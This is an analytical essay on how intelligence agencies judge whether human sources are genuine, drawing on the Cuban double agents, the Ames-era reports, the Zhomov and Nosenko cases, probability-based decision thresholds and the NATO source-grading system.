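Aspillaga was himself a walk-in with a sensational story, and some people doubted him. A former senior American counterintelligence official told the Miami Herald in September 1987 that he sounded "more like a cop", whose job was probably to protect Cuban officials in Czechoslovakia. The official compared him to Anatoly Golitsyn, a KGB defector who had claimed, often without evidence, that Soviet spies riddled Western services. A source close to the Cuban government, who had an obvious reason to belittle Aspillaga, said he was a low-level consular official who looked after students. But intelligence officers often pose as consular officials.

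The best evidence that Aspillaga was credible was that he knew names and dates. He said he had taken part in at least 55 double-agent operations against the CIA, and the agency could check his account of them against its own files. An ordinary consular official would probably not have known who the CIA's secret agents were.

A Cuban officer sent to deceive the CIA would also have known the names, and he might have named honest agents as doubles so that the CIA would drop them. But to make that story credible, Cuba would have had to give up a deception that had worked for two decades, which seems far too much to sacrifice. The television series supports Aspillaga's account less than it appears to, because Cuba would have confirmed a false defector's story too. It did show that Cuban intelligence had watched American officers at their hiding places and held the CIA's radios. Aspillaga also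 survived an assassination attempt in London in 1988, and such an attempt would be odd if he was still working for Castro.

This evidence supports what Aspillaga said about the double agents, but not everything else he said. He also told the CIA that, hours before President Kennedy's assassination, he was ordered to turn his radio antennas towards Texas. Coffey points out that no other source supports this. Kirkus Reviews cautioned that outsiders would find Latell's book hard to evaluate because so much of it rests on conversations with Aspillaga.

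### Which tests the doubles passed

Several of the doubles had passed CIA polygraph tests. Neither Coffey's review nor the newspaper reports of 1987 and 1988 mention this, and it is unclear how many agents took the test or what the examiners asked. If the CIA dropped agents who failed, all the tested agents still working in 1987 would have passed, whether or not the test could detect doubles. Judging the test would require knowing how many doubles and how many honest Cubans the CIA had dropped for failing it.

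The doubles would also have passed most checks on their identity and access, because they really held the jobs they claimed. The ten at the press conference included an airline cabin inspector, a tuna boat captain, a physician, and officials of the sugar ministry and the national bank. One of them, the communications expert Eduardo Leal, said the CIA had given him a medal at the suggestion of its director, William Casey.

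The CIA had some warning signs at the time. Its officers had met the double agents in Spain, Panama, India and Japan. Cubans who were allowed to travel were more likely than most to have their government's trust, and case officers could have taken this into account. But Cubans who never left the island were much harder to meet, so if the CIA had rejected travellers, it would have had few people left to recruit.

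An agent's long survival was also a reason to suspect him rather than trust him. Suppose the CIA starts with 24 honest agents in Cuba and 24 controlled ones, and each year Cuban intelligence catches one in ten of the remaining honest agents and leaves its own in place. After ten years about 8 honest agents remain (24 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 8.4), and three-quarters of the CIA's agents are controlled. After twenty years fewer than 3 honest agents remain, and almost nine in ten are controlled. Cuba could therefore have ended up controlling nearly all the agents still reporting even if many of the CIA's recruits had been honest.

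Other features look suspicious only in hindsight. A double agent with a steady job who reported reliably and used his radio as instructed would have looked just like a good agent. The CIA's officers weren't necessarily careless in handling their agents, either. Coffey mentions a Cuban case officer who, after defecting, asked to meet his CIA counterpart because he so admired how that officer had run a doubled agent.

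The Cubans succeeded partly because they were good at running double agents. Their service had learned from the Soviets to treat double agents as its first line of defence, and it recruited committed supporters of the revolution, some of them teenagers. One defector told Latell that 95 per cent of Cuban agents worked without pay. Another described a version of the stake-out in which the Cubans learned that a CIA officer was interested in a particular Latin American and recruited him first. Latell told an audience in 2012 that the agency had "grossly underestimated the Cubans", though he was speaking with 25 years of hindsight.

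The evidence about the CIA's own habits is firmer, though it comes mainly from its Soviet cases. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995), then the agency's director, said its managers had neglected counterintelligence and staffed it poorly. He promised to reward officers for the quality of the agents they recruited rather than the number. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) quotes Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, on officers' refusal to believe that their own agents might be false, "particularly when promotions were involved". An officer whose career depends on how many Cubans he recruits has little reason to look hard for double agents among them.

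### East Germany and the count of nearly 100

Markus Wolf, East Germany's longtime spymaster, made almost the same claim as Aspillaga. In his memoir, quoted by the Washington Free Beacon, he wrote that by the late 1980s he knew that every CIA agent in East Germany had either worked for his side from the start or become a double agent. Wolf's service identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans and sent him double agents. Two officers of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, wrote in 2009 that they had detected every CIA operation on their territory.

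These men were boasting, and like Aspillaga they could not have known about agents they never found. Robert Gates is a better witness because, as a former CIA director, he had no reason to exaggerate the agency's failures. He acknowledged that double agents had duped the CIA in both Cuba and East Germany.

Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian, counted nearly 100 false recruits across the Cuban, East German and Soviet cases. His total doesn't independently confirm the Cuban figure, because it includes the four dozen Cubans whom Aspillaga exposed. The Free Beacon says that Cuba ran these Cubans over forty years, but Castro had been in power for only 28 when Aspillaga defected. Fischer had sued the CIA in 1996, alleging that it mistreated him for criticising how it handled the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow.

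A CIA spokesman declined to comment on Fischer's article, and none of the three former officials the Free Beacon interviewed disputed his number. According to Fischer, the agency argued in its defence that the doubles had supplied some good intelligence even while under hostile control, which, if true, would lessen the harm they did but not change his count.

The agency had genuine agents in the Soviet Union until Ames betrayed them, so the newspaper's headline was wrong to add that all of the CIA's recruits in the three countries had fooled the CIA.

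### Reports without a warning

Ames worked in the CIA's Soviet division. In June 1985 he sold the KGB the identities of more than a dozen Soviet citizens who were secretly working for the United States, and he kept spying until his arrest in February 1994. At least nine people died because of what he did in 1985. He also told the KGB how the CIA tested its agents, and the KGB used what it learned from him to supply the CIA with controlled sources.

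The CIA knew or suspected that some of these sources were double agents, but did not always warn the people who read their reports. Deutch disclosed this on 31 October 1995, citing a special report by the agency's Inspector General, who recommended holding 12 officers responsible. The CIA's rules allowed it to distribute information from a double agent if the report clearly described the source as one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995), Deutch said in December that the agency had sent out 35 reports from known doubles and 60 from suspected ones without a proper warning.

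Deutch said three of the 95 reports had reached a president. A month earlier Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had put the number at 11. Specter also said one officer had passed on information from double agents 27 times. Three former CIA directors said they had not known about the reports and should not be blamed.

In Cuba, the CIA had failed to discover that its agents were false. In these cases, its officers correctly suspected a problem, but the analysts and policymakers who needed to know were never told. Similarly, in 2002 analysts used a report from an Iraqi defector after the Defense Intelligence Agency had denounced him as a fabricator.

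Politicians disagreed about the damage. Specter at first said the reports had led the United States to waste billions of dollars on weapons, but later became more guarded. Larry Combest, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, replied in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports* (1995) that the material was genuine and that the KGB had released it to establish its agents' credentials. Deutch took a position between the two, saying the effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to "measurable but only on the margin". Specter and a colleague objected that the CIA had not fully reviewed all the reports.

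Even if Combest was right that every document was genuine, readers still needed the warning. The KGB could have released only the plans for its most impressive missiles and withheld the records of the ones that failed. An analyst who knew that an adversary had chosen the documents could at least have asked what was missing.

### A volunteer on the night train

Aleksandr Zhomov is an unusually well-documented controlled source from these years. He was a KGB officer who volunteered to the CIA in 1987, and the agency code-named him GTPROLOGUE. Orleans has reconstructed the case from memoirs and other public sources, some of which conflict. A book by two CIA veterans dates the start of the case a year later than Orleans does.

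By 1987 the CIA badly wanted to know why it had lost so many agents in Moscow. The KGB needed an explanation that would keep the CIA from looking for a traitor, so Zhomov attributed the losses to brilliant KGB surveillance and poor CIA methods. He was believable because, at 32, he had served in the KGB for ten years and supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow.

In May 1987 Zhomov approached Jack Downing, the CIA's Moscow station chief, on the overnight train to Leningrad and handed him a long note and recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. Zhomov wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing and that he wanted to go to America. He also dictated how they would communicate. Every Friday evening Downing was to park outside one of several restaurants or cinemas and leave his car unlocked. Zhomov would pretend to be searching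 Downing's briefcase on the KGB's behalf, leave documents in it and take any letter from the CIA. This arrangement gave Downing no chance to question him in person.

In June Zhomov warned that the KGB was about to send the station false volunteers. People matching his descriptions began to appear in July and kept coming for months. He also supplied a complete and accurate list of the agents the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986. Both the warning and the list passed the CIA's checks, but this didn't show that Zhomov was genuine, because the KGB had made the arrests and could send the volunteers whenever it liked. Orleans calls the campaign costly for the KGB, but although it took effort, it gave away hardly any secrets the CIA could use.

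The CIA knowingly ran the false volunteers because turning them away might have exposed Zhomov. The volunteers soon took up most of the Moscow station's time.

Some officers thought from the start that Zhomov was suspiciously well timed and well placed. But he seemed more credible because many in the CIA's Soviet division believed that the KGB never used its own staff officers as dangles, since they knew too much and might really defect. The belief grew out of a 1971 study in which Burton Gerber, a CIA officer, found no such case. Orleans notes that Gerber does not seem to have claimed it would never happen.

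Past cases gave only limited support to the rule that the KGB did not use staff officers as dangles. If one KGB dangle in ten had been a staff officer, a review of twenty dangles would still have had a 12 per cent chance of finding none (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The CIA would also have recorded as genuine any staff officer who had successfully deceived it. Ames had worked in the division and coached the KGB on its dangles, so he probably told it about the rule, which would have made a staff officer the best person to send.

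Gerber, who now headed the division, and his deputy, Redmond, decided to accept Zhomov despite their suspicions. He would be valuable if he was genuine, and if he was a dangle, his reports would still show what the KGB wanted the CIA to believe. This was sensible as long as the CIA risked little on him, but it was already making large sacrifices on the chance that he was genuine by running the false volunteers to protect him.

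As the doubts accumulated, most of them had an answer.

| Reason for doubt | How officers could answer it |
|---|---|
| He appeared just when the CIA most wanted his information | They believed the KGB never sent staff officers |
| He never met anyone for a long talk | His own surveillance teams would notice his absence |
| He gave vague or improbable answers to test questions | Some managers feared that pressing him would "make him mad" |
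| He held back his most sensitive information | He promised to deliver it once he was out of Russia |
| The KGB carelessly exposed two of its false volunteers | They put it down to the KGB's usual poor work |

Most of these answers were plausible on their own, but they did not fit together well. Zhomov said the KGB in Moscow was superb, while the station excused an obvious blunder by denying this. He wanted to go to America and was saving his best secrets for the journey, yet he never asked when he could leave.

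In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former officer of Zhomov's directorate, defected to the FBI. CIA officers showed him a photograph of GTPROLOGUE, and he recognised the man as Zhomov. He said Zhomov was happily married and doted on his daughter. By April 1990 the five people at headquarters who knew about the case were taking an informal vote after every exchange with Zhomov, and a majority judged him genuine in only about half of the votes.

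The CIA finally tested Zhomov by trying to bring him out of the Soviet Union, which the KGB could hardly allow. Zhomov supplied photographs for an altered American passport and received it in Moscow. He was to leave Russia for Estonia on 10 July 1990 and take a ferry to Helsinki, but four days later he had not arrived. That night a man, possibly Zhomov, slipped the new station chief's wife an angry note on the Leningrad train, saying that the identity in the passport was too risky to use. When the couple reached Leningrad, they saw Zhomov openly working with the team following them. The CIA concluded that the KGB had controlled him all along.

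If a genuine volunteer would have made the journey 70 per cent of the time and a controlled one never, Zhomov's absence had a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which would lower the probability that he was genuine from 50 to 23 per cent. His arrival would have been much stronger evidence in his favour, because the KGB would have lost a well-informed officer. In running the test, the CIA revealed an escape route and one of its altered passports to the KGB.

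It is unclear how much the KGB gained. Orleans finds no evidence that Zhomov persuaded the CIA to accept his explanation over the possibility of a traitor, but Zhomov may have delayed Ames's discovery. Some writers, including Fischer, have said the CIA paid Zhomov about $1 million. Orleans accepts that it paid him well but considers that figure unproven.

Orleans concludes that officers should never treat a source's reports alone as proof of his good faith, and should consider six methods together: corroborating his reports, giving him specific tasks, investigating his background, testing him with a polygraph, watching him, and recruiting someone inside the opposing service. In Moscow the KGB could obstruct all six. Orleans also recommends studying the opponent's habits closely. This is good advice as long as officers don't treat a habit as a rule, as they did with the KGB's reluctance to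 send staff officers.

Zhomov's information also seems to have harmed an honest man. In 1989 the CIA discarded the reporting of Sergey Fedorenko, a former academic who had left the Soviet Union with official permission, because Zhomov's claims about dangles suggested that the KGB might control Fedorenko. Ames was one of the few CIA officers who disagreed.

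## What does it cost to reject an honest source?

Sergey Fedorenko lost his credibility with the CIA because another man lied. The agency had treated Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, far more harshly in the 1960s. It imprisoned him because it believed he was a plant, a controlled source posing as a defector, and later decided that he had been genuine.

Nosenko served in the KGB's Second Chief Directorate, which watched foreigners inside the Soviet Union. He approached an American diplomat on 5 June 1962 while in Geneva with a Soviet disarmament delegation, according to the CIA's *Counterintelligence in the Case of Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* (1976). He told CIA officers about KGB operations against Americans and Britons. He had a wife and child at home and did not want to defect, but he agreed to meet the CIA whenever he travelled to the West.

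Nosenko came back to Geneva in January 1964, two months after Lee Harvey Oswald had killed President Kennedy, and now wanted to defect at once. He said that he had been in charge of the KGB's file on Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never even questioned Oswald. CIA officers already believed that the KGB was directing Nosenko. They brought him to the United States in February, and in April they locked him up and began a hostile interrogation. Heuer, who followed the case as a CIA officer and later read the files, writes that they used psychological intimidation and physical hardship. They also manipulated the polygraph to pressure him, which made it useless as a test.

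### Six studies and two medals

In August 1966 Richard Helms, by then the CIA's director, gave the Soviet Bloc Division sixty days to conclude its case on Nosenko. In February 1967 the division's deputy chief, Tennent Bagley, submitted 835 pages describing hundreds of gaps and discrepancies in Nosenko's story. Bagley concluded that Nosenko had probably never been a KGB officer. But Anatoly Golitsyn, a defector whom Bagley's side trusted, had confirmed that he knew of Nosenko as a KGB officer.

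Gordon Stewart, a senior officer who reviewed the report for the CIA's leaders, agreed that many of Nosenko's statements were plainly false. But he thought personal motives, poor memory and coincidence might explain them, and said the report read like a prosecutor's brief. The division cut the report to 407 pages, and this version became the CIA's *The Examination of the Bona Fides of a KGB Defector* (1968). By then Helms had given the case to the Office of Security.

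In October 1967 Bruce Solie, a security officer, began nine months of friendly questioning to learn as much as possible from Nosenko and let him give one coherent account. Nosenko passed a polygraph test in August 1968, and Solie cleared him in October. Three officers from the Soviet Bloc Division then re-examined the discrepancies, found only 14 that any of them considered important, and in January 1969 voted two to one for Nosenko. The dissenter had become much less sure of his view. In March the CIA hired Nosenko as a consultant. Helms, who had given Bagley a medal about four years earlier for supposedly unmasking Nosenko, gave Solie one for rehabilitating him.

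The CIA recalled John Hart from retirement to lead the 1976 study, often called "The Monster Plot", which also concluded in Nosenko's favour. Bagley tried to reopen the case in 1981, but Jack Fieldhouse, the officer assigned to investigate, rejected his arguments point by point. These four favourable studies drew on many of the same files, so they are not independent confirmations.

### Five ways to look for deception

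Heuer's article asks why capable officers reached opposite conclusions about the same man. He finds that they were using different criteria.

| Criterion | What the analyst asks | Who relied on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Did the adversary have a reason and a chance to deceive? | Bagley and other early doubters | It shows only what could have happened |
| Anomalies and inconsistencies | Is the story coherent, and does it fit the known facts? | The Soviet Bloc Division, both against Nosenko and later for him | Analysts seldom know what is normal in an adversary's service |
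| Litmus test | Does the source agree with something already known to be reliable? | The doubters, when judging other sources | The standard may be wrong |
| Cost accounting | Has the adversary given up more than it could gain? | Solie and others who believed Nosenko | Nobody knows how much the adversary would sacrifice |
| Predictive test | What should happen next if the source is false? | Nobody, explicitly | Analysts must be willing to find out that they are wrong |

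The motive looked convincing in 1962. Western services had just discovered Soviet agents high in British and West German intelligence. Golitsyn, who had defected six months before Nosenko's approach, said there was a Soviet agent in American intelligence too, and predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. Nosenko then reported on about ten of the KGB operations Golitsyn had described. He also had an explanation for the KGB's arrest of Pyotr Popov, a CIA source in Soviet military intelligence, that didn't involve a Soviet agent in American intelligence. He said a maid had dusted an American diplomat's clothes with a special powder, and a sensor in the Soviet postal system had picked out the letters the diplomat mailed for the CIA.

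If Nosenko's explanation of Popov's arrest was true, the arrest was no evidence of a mole, a Soviet agent inside the CIA. James Angleton, who headed the agency's Counterintelligence Staff, and officers who shared his suspicions thought the explanation was meant to protect the mole. Their reasoning became circular. They distrusted Nosenko because they believed there was a mole, and they grew more certain of it because the KGB seemed to have sent Nosenko to hide him.

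Solie's side looked at the secrets Nosenko had revealed. Golitsyn had said only that the KGB had bugged the American embassy in Moscow. Nosenko said which offices were bugged and where in them to look, and the State Department tore out walls and found 52 microphones, 47 of them still working. Solie's questioning also led investigators to open at least nine new cases. The doubters sometimes discounted such information either because another defector had already reported the operation, so Nosenko had given nothing away, or because nobody else had, so they could not confirm it. An analyst who reasons this way cannot treat any report as evidence that a source is honest.

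A predictive test might have shown the doubters this. They expected Nosenko to confess, investigators to find the mole, and most of his leads to prove worthless. Instead, he admitted only to some self-serving lies, a long search found no mole, and many of the leads were good. If half of all controlled prisoners would have confessed under such treatment, and no honest ones would, his refusal should have halved the odds that he was controlled. Because the doubters had not written down their predictions, they could explain away each failure. Golitsyn's prediction was also too vague to be a good test, since almost any later KGB defector could have seemed to fulfil it. Nosenko never criticised Golitsyn, and in three of the most important cases both men had reported, Nosenko's fuller details helped investigators stop the KGB.

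Heuer says a complete analysis needs all five criteria because each directs attention to different evidence. Bagley's colleagues questioned Nosenko to find contradictions, and Solie questioned him to obtain information, so each side collected more of what it already valued. Heuer doesn't give a formula for combining the criteria, but an analyst could use likelihood ratios.

Heuer, who came to defend Nosenko, had himself believed in the plot from 1965. He changed his mind as the theory's predictions failed and good intelligence kept arriving from sources who, if the theory were right, were false. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he feared that his position in the dispute would keep him from rising further in operations.

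### Three discrepancies that dissolved

In 1962 Nosenko told the CIA that the KGB had recruited an American sergeant at the Moscow embassy who repaired code machines. The officer taking notes spoke mediocre Russian. A native speaker later dictated an English version from poor recordings, but generally followed the faulty notes. The repairman became a "mechanic", and readers assumed he worked in a garage. When Nosenko corrected this in 1964, his interrogators accused him of changing his story. The CIA had no faithful Russian transcript until 1965, and did not realise how much harm the errors had done until 1968 or 1969.

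Nosenko's job caused a more serious misunderstanding. He said he had been deputy chief of the section working against the embassy in 1960 and 1961, but he didn't know about several operations that the CIA had learned of from other sources. His interrogators had assumed that a deputy knew everything his chief knew, as an American deputy would. In 1968 someone finally researched the word he had used, *zamestitel*, and found that it had a broader meaning, in this case probably closer to "assistant". The CIA had given him a known-answer test without knowing what a man in his job should have known. The translation doesn't explain every gap, and Heuer also blames Nosenko's mediocre work and his habit of exaggerating his importance.

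Nosenko also gave three different dates for joining the KGB, to hide that he had graduated a year late after failing an examination in Marxism-Leninism. His father had been a Soviet minister, and family friends had got him into the KGB and kept him there. Heuer points out that a man reciting a false biography would surely have memorised such an important date. If an embarrassed but honest defector would give inconsistent dates 30 per cent of the time and a trained plant 10 per cent, the inconsistency was three times as likely from an honest defector and so counted in Nosenko's favour.

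Bagley's report depended on the number of discrepancies as much as on any one of them. Suppose a hundred small discrepancies are each 1.2 times as likely to come from a controlled source as from an honest one. If they are independent, they favour control by

1.2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 83 million to one

If one bad transcript produced several discrepancies in a source's story, together they are little more evidence against the source than any one of them. Nosenko's discrepancies came from a handful of causes, including bad transcripts, his vanity and the CIA's ignorance of his directorate, so counting each one separately greatly exaggerated the evidence against him.

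### What Bagley still had to say

Some of the discrepancies remain unresolved. Angleton's staff thought Moscow had sent Nosenko to mislead the Americans about Oswald (The Washington Times, 2023). Hart, who defended Nosenko as a source, told Congress in 1978 that Nosenko's account of Oswald was "incredible" and suggested ignoring it. Heuer calls that account the most significant remaining mystery.

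Bagley's *Spy Wars* (2007) argued again that Nosenko was a plant. One of its better arguments concerns a document Nosenko brought to Geneva in 1964. It authorised him to travel in search of Cherepanov, a fugitive KGB man, and gave his rank as lieutenant colonel. Under questioning, Nosenko admitted that he had been only a captain. Bagley asks why an official paper contained the same lie Nosenko was telling, and why he still had it when KGB rules required him to hand it in. He also asks why a Soviet official in Paris later offered Western journalists the family story of "Colonel" Nosenko.

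A mistranslation cannot explain the rank on the travel order. Nosenko might have falsified it himself, since he had once used false KGB papers to get treatment for a venereal disease under another name, but nobody has shown that he did. The document is evidence for Bagley's view, but it has to be weighed against the microphones, the KGB agents Nosenko exposed, and later Soviet sources who reported that his defection had genuinely distressed the KGB.

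Bagley's theory also requires that Nosenko was protecting a mole. Jefferson Morley, a journalist who has read *Spy Wars*, objects that the theory's supporters could not name a plausible candidate, or any operation a mole had betrayed, even after parts of the KGB's archives opened.

Hart called the chance of such a deception negligible. That was too strong, as Zhomov's approach in 1987 showed, but the KGB kept Zhomov on Soviet territory. Had Nosenko been a plant, the KGB would have had to hand him over to the Americans for good and trust him to keep its secret through years of imprisonment. He was probably genuine, though Hart concedes that nobody can be certain about any defector.

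### Nosenko as a yardstick

Once CIA officers were sure that Nosenko was false, they used him to judge other sources, and anyone who supported his story became a suspect. About a dozen sources eventually fell under suspicion this way.

Cherepanov was one of them. In October 1963 he gave an American couple in Moscow a packet of KGB documents for the embassy. A diplomat there feared a provocation, copied the papers and returned the originals to the Soviets, and the KGB soon identified Cherepanov as their source. The papers supported Nosenko's account of how the KGB had caught Popov. Nosenko said he had joined the hunt for Cherepanov, which suggested the papers were genuine. When the CIA decided that Nosenko was a plant, it concluded that Cherepanov must have been one too.

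Yuriy Loginov, whom the KGB was training to live abroad under a false identity, volunteered to the CIA in 1961. He later brought it a top-secret KGB manual on recruiting Americans, which the agency judged authentic and used to improve security. But he also reported watching the KGB search Cherepanov's country house, which was next to Loginov's father's, and said that the KGB had cancelled his mission to Canada because of Nosenko's defection. Officers who believed in the plot thought the KGB had given up the manual to make him credible.

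In 1967 the South Africans arrested Loginov by arrangement with the CIA. They held him in solitary confinement for six months, and then two CIA officers questioned him for more than three months, but he would not say that the KGB had sent him. East Germany offered to take him in a prisoner exchange, which the CIA encouraged although Loginov begged not to go. At the exchange point in July 1969 he resisted for four hours before his captors forced him across. Later reports suggested that the Soviets may have executed him. The CIA had condemned Loginov partly because he agreed with Nosenko. By the time of the exchange, it had withdrawn its verdict on Nosenko and had been paying him for four months, but it did not rescue Loginov.

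### The damage to the CIA

Hart's study argues that the plot theory "shattered the whole basis for confirmation". If Moscow might be coordinating every source, the doubters could not treat any source as independent. No amount of agreement between sources could then count in anyone's favour, and it could even be a sign of deception.

The study illustrates the lost opportunities with two Soviet diplomats, Vladimir Suslov at the United Nations in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev at UNESCO in Paris. Nosenko knew both well and urged the CIA to recruit them. Other sources confirmed that they might be open to an approach, but in July 1964 the Soviet division took some of this confirmation as a sign that the KGB was offering them. The division occasionally tried to follow up the leads, but Hart's team could not determine how good those efforts were. It is not known whether either man would have agreed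 to be recruited.

Most of the CIA's important Soviet sources up to 1970 had volunteered, so treating volunteers as enemies was especially harmful. Several senior officers told Hart's team that the theory had set the agency's work back by years. The CIA's inspector general had already criticised the Soviet Bloc Division in 1968 for "excessive pessimism". Heuer adds that the search for the mole permanently damaged the careers of several innocent officers.

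Hart's evidence has limits. His team consisted of long-serving CIA insiders, had no time to examine most of the operational files, and hardly covered the FBI's part in the affair. Bagley broke off his conversation with Hart and later complained that the team had not interviewed the counterintelligence analysts who had worked on the case for nine years. According to the study, "Nobody knows" how many more agents and defectors the CIA might have gained.

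The reaction against Angleton may also have done harm. An editor's introduction to Heuer's article suggests that clearing Nosenko helped to discredit Angleton's approach permanently and contributed to a years-long reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames.

### How sure should a service be?

A service has to choose between the two errors before it knows the truth. Let *p* be the probability that a source is honest. Suppose that accepting a false source costs 9 units and rejecting an honest one costs 1. The expected costs are then

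- if the service accepts him: 9 × (1 − *p*)
- if the service rejects him: 1 × *p*

Accepting the source does less expected harm than rejecting him when 9(1 − *p*) is less than *p*. This is true when *p* is above 0.9, or when the odds that he is honest are better than 9 to 1. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, and if accepting a false source is 99 times as harmful as rejecting an honest one, it is 0.99.

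These costs are hard to estimate, and officers are likely to underestimate the cost of rejecting an honest source. Accepting a false source may cause a scandal, but officers may never learn what a rejected source could have told them. They may also forget the effects on other sources. If rejecting one honest source leads the service to reject two others of equal value, the cost triples and the threshold falls to 9 / (9 + 3), or 0.75.

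The threshold also depends on what the service would do with the information. Suppose leaving a working microphone in an embassy is 19 times as harmful as opening a wall and finding nothing. The State Department should then open the wall if the report has more than a 5 per cent chance of being true. Relying on Nosenko's word about Oswald would require far more confidence. The CIA could have acted on his microphone report and withheld judgement on his Oswald report, without deciding whether he was a good source in general.

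This suggests a third choice, which is to keep the source but attach a caveat, a warning that tells readers what the service doubts and why. Officers would check his leads, tell him nothing they wanted to hide from his possible masters, and refuse to rest an important decision on his word alone. Suppose this costs 0.3 units if he is honest, because some good reports receive too little weight, and 1 unit if he is false, because checking wastes time and some deception gets through. The expected costs are:

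| Probability that he is honest | Accept | Reject | Keep under caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 98% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

With these numbers, the caveat has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability is between about 59 and 96 per cent. It also keeps the source talking, so the service can learn more about him. Solie's questioning produced cases that the hostile interrogation had missed.

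However, keeping a doubtful source can take up a lot of an agency's time. In November 1964 Bagley and a colleague told Helms that they could take whatever the KGB offered through Vakhrushev and sort the good from the bad. Helms replied that this had already taken them months with Nosenko. Protecting Zhomov later took up most of the Moscow station's time. If the loss from keeping a false source is 4 units instead of 1, the caveat is best only between about 85 and 94 per cent. The lower figure also assumes that the warning reaches everyone who uses the reports, which did not always happen with double agents' reports in the Ames years.

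## How do agencies validate sources today, and how well?

An agency needs to know how often its checks are wrong before it can weigh the harm of accepting a false source against the harm of rejecting an honest one. No public figure seems to exist for how often validation succeeds, and an agency would struggle to calculate one. A false source who passes is recorded as honest, so the agency can count only the mistakes it later discovers. Outsiders can at least examine how officers grade their sources and whether agencies follow their own rules.

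### A letter for the source and a number for the report

NATO forces grade a report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the likely truth of its content. The system is often called the Admiralty Code, and according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), it has been widely used in defence and security since the 1940s.

The grades are words, so readers have to decide how much confidence each expresses. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), Samet asked 37 US Army captains nearing the end of an intelligence course how likely a report was to be true if it carried only a letter or only a number. The table shows their average answers.

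| Source | Chance the report is true | Information | Chance the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 86% | 1: Confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: Usually reliable | 73% | 2: Probably true | 79% |
| C: Fairly reliable | 57% | 3: Possibly true | 61% |
| D: Not usually reliable | 36% | 4: Doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: Unreliable | 18% | 5: Improbable | 21% |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | Not asked | 6: Truth cannot be judged | Not asked |

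The clerk in the transport ministry would begin with an F, which means that nobody yet knows how reliable he is, not that he is less reliable than a source graded E. If his story about the tankers fitted what the service already knew about the missile base, the report might be an F2.

The letter grade for a source's reliability combines separate judgments that may not agree. The encyclopedia entry *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces the US Army's definitions, under which an A means no doubt about the source's "authenticity, trustworthiness, or competency" and a history of complete reliability. A source controlled by an opposing service can build that history with chickenfeed, which is genuine but low-value information. The Germans could have graded GARBO highly on his record while MI5 was writing his reports.

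Samet's captains largely agreed on the order of the grades. When they estimated the chance that a report was true for each combination of letter and number, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed much more about the probabilities. "Fairly reliable" (C) meant a 40 per cent chance to one captain and an 80 per cent chance to another. An officer who writes C because he thinks a report is slightly more likely false than true may therefore persuade a commander to act on it. Samet excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because some of their answers were incoherent, so agreement among ordinary users may have been worse.

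### Do officers keep the two grades apart?

Army doctrine told officers to judge the source and the information independently. A report would be rated A5 if a trustworthy source said something improbable, and E1 if a known liar said something that other people had confirmed.

In practice, officers seldom graded a source and its information at different levels. Samet describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from an Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports graded both the source and the information. Of those, 87 per cent had matching grades, such as A1 or C3, and 74 per cent were graded B2. In a follow-on study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer about one time in seven on the source and about half the time on the information. A flow chart that led them through the decision did not help.

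Only 10 of the 37 captains in Samet's study treated the grades for source reliability and report credibility as independent. The rest expected a C source to produce a 3 report, and 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements separately.

Reliable sources should produce more true reports than unreliable ones, so matching grades are not always a mistake. But an officer with no other evidence about a report may write 2 simply because the source is a B. A reader who takes the number as separate evidence then counts the source's reputation twice. If the reader starts at 50 per cent and uses the averages in the table, a B gives odds of 0.73 / 0.27, or 2.7 to 1, and a 2 gives 0.79 / 0.21, or 3.8 to 1. Multiplying them gives about 10 to 1, a probability of 91 per cent, when the evidence supports only 73 per cent. Samet's captains gave a B2 report a probability of 81 per cent.

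The captains also gave the number far more weight than the letter. They thought an E1 report was about 75 per cent likely to be true and an A5 report only 38 per cent. This is sensible if the confirmation is independent, but if it is circular, as it was with the uranium reports from Niger, the 1 may hide that the original source was weak.

Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single probability that a report is true, and 21 of the captains favoured a single scale of some kind. A probability would be much clearer than "fairly reliable". But an analyst who later learned that the source was a fabricator could not tell how much of a reported 80 per cent probability had depended on him. A report could avoid this by giving a probability and stating separately what is known about the source and what evidence supports the claim.

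### New rules after 2005

The Curveball case was one reason for reform, and scandals at the FBI were another. James "Whitey" Bulger, a Boston gangster, committed murder while he was an FBI informant, and fled prosecution after his handling agent warned him. The FBI suspected that Katrina Leung, its longtime informant on China, had been working for Beijing. A 2006 review of her case by the Justice Department's inspector general found a belief within the FBI that "the field was supreme" and that headquarters was there to support it. The FBI then created units at headquarters to review sources independently of the agents who ran them.

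In December 2006 the Attorney General issued revised guidelines for FBI informants, which require a review of every informant each year. Informants registered for more than five consecutive years must also have a deeper review every five years, and a committee of FBI and Justice Department officials must approve the continued use of many of them.

Other changes affected all American intelligence agencies. In October 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued a directive requiring analysts to describe the quality of their sources in finished reports. Another directive, which took effect in January 2008, set common validation standards for everyone who collects human intelligence. Outsiders have a harder time judging whether agencies now recall discredited reports more reliably, since most of these reports are secret.

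### The FBI's backlog

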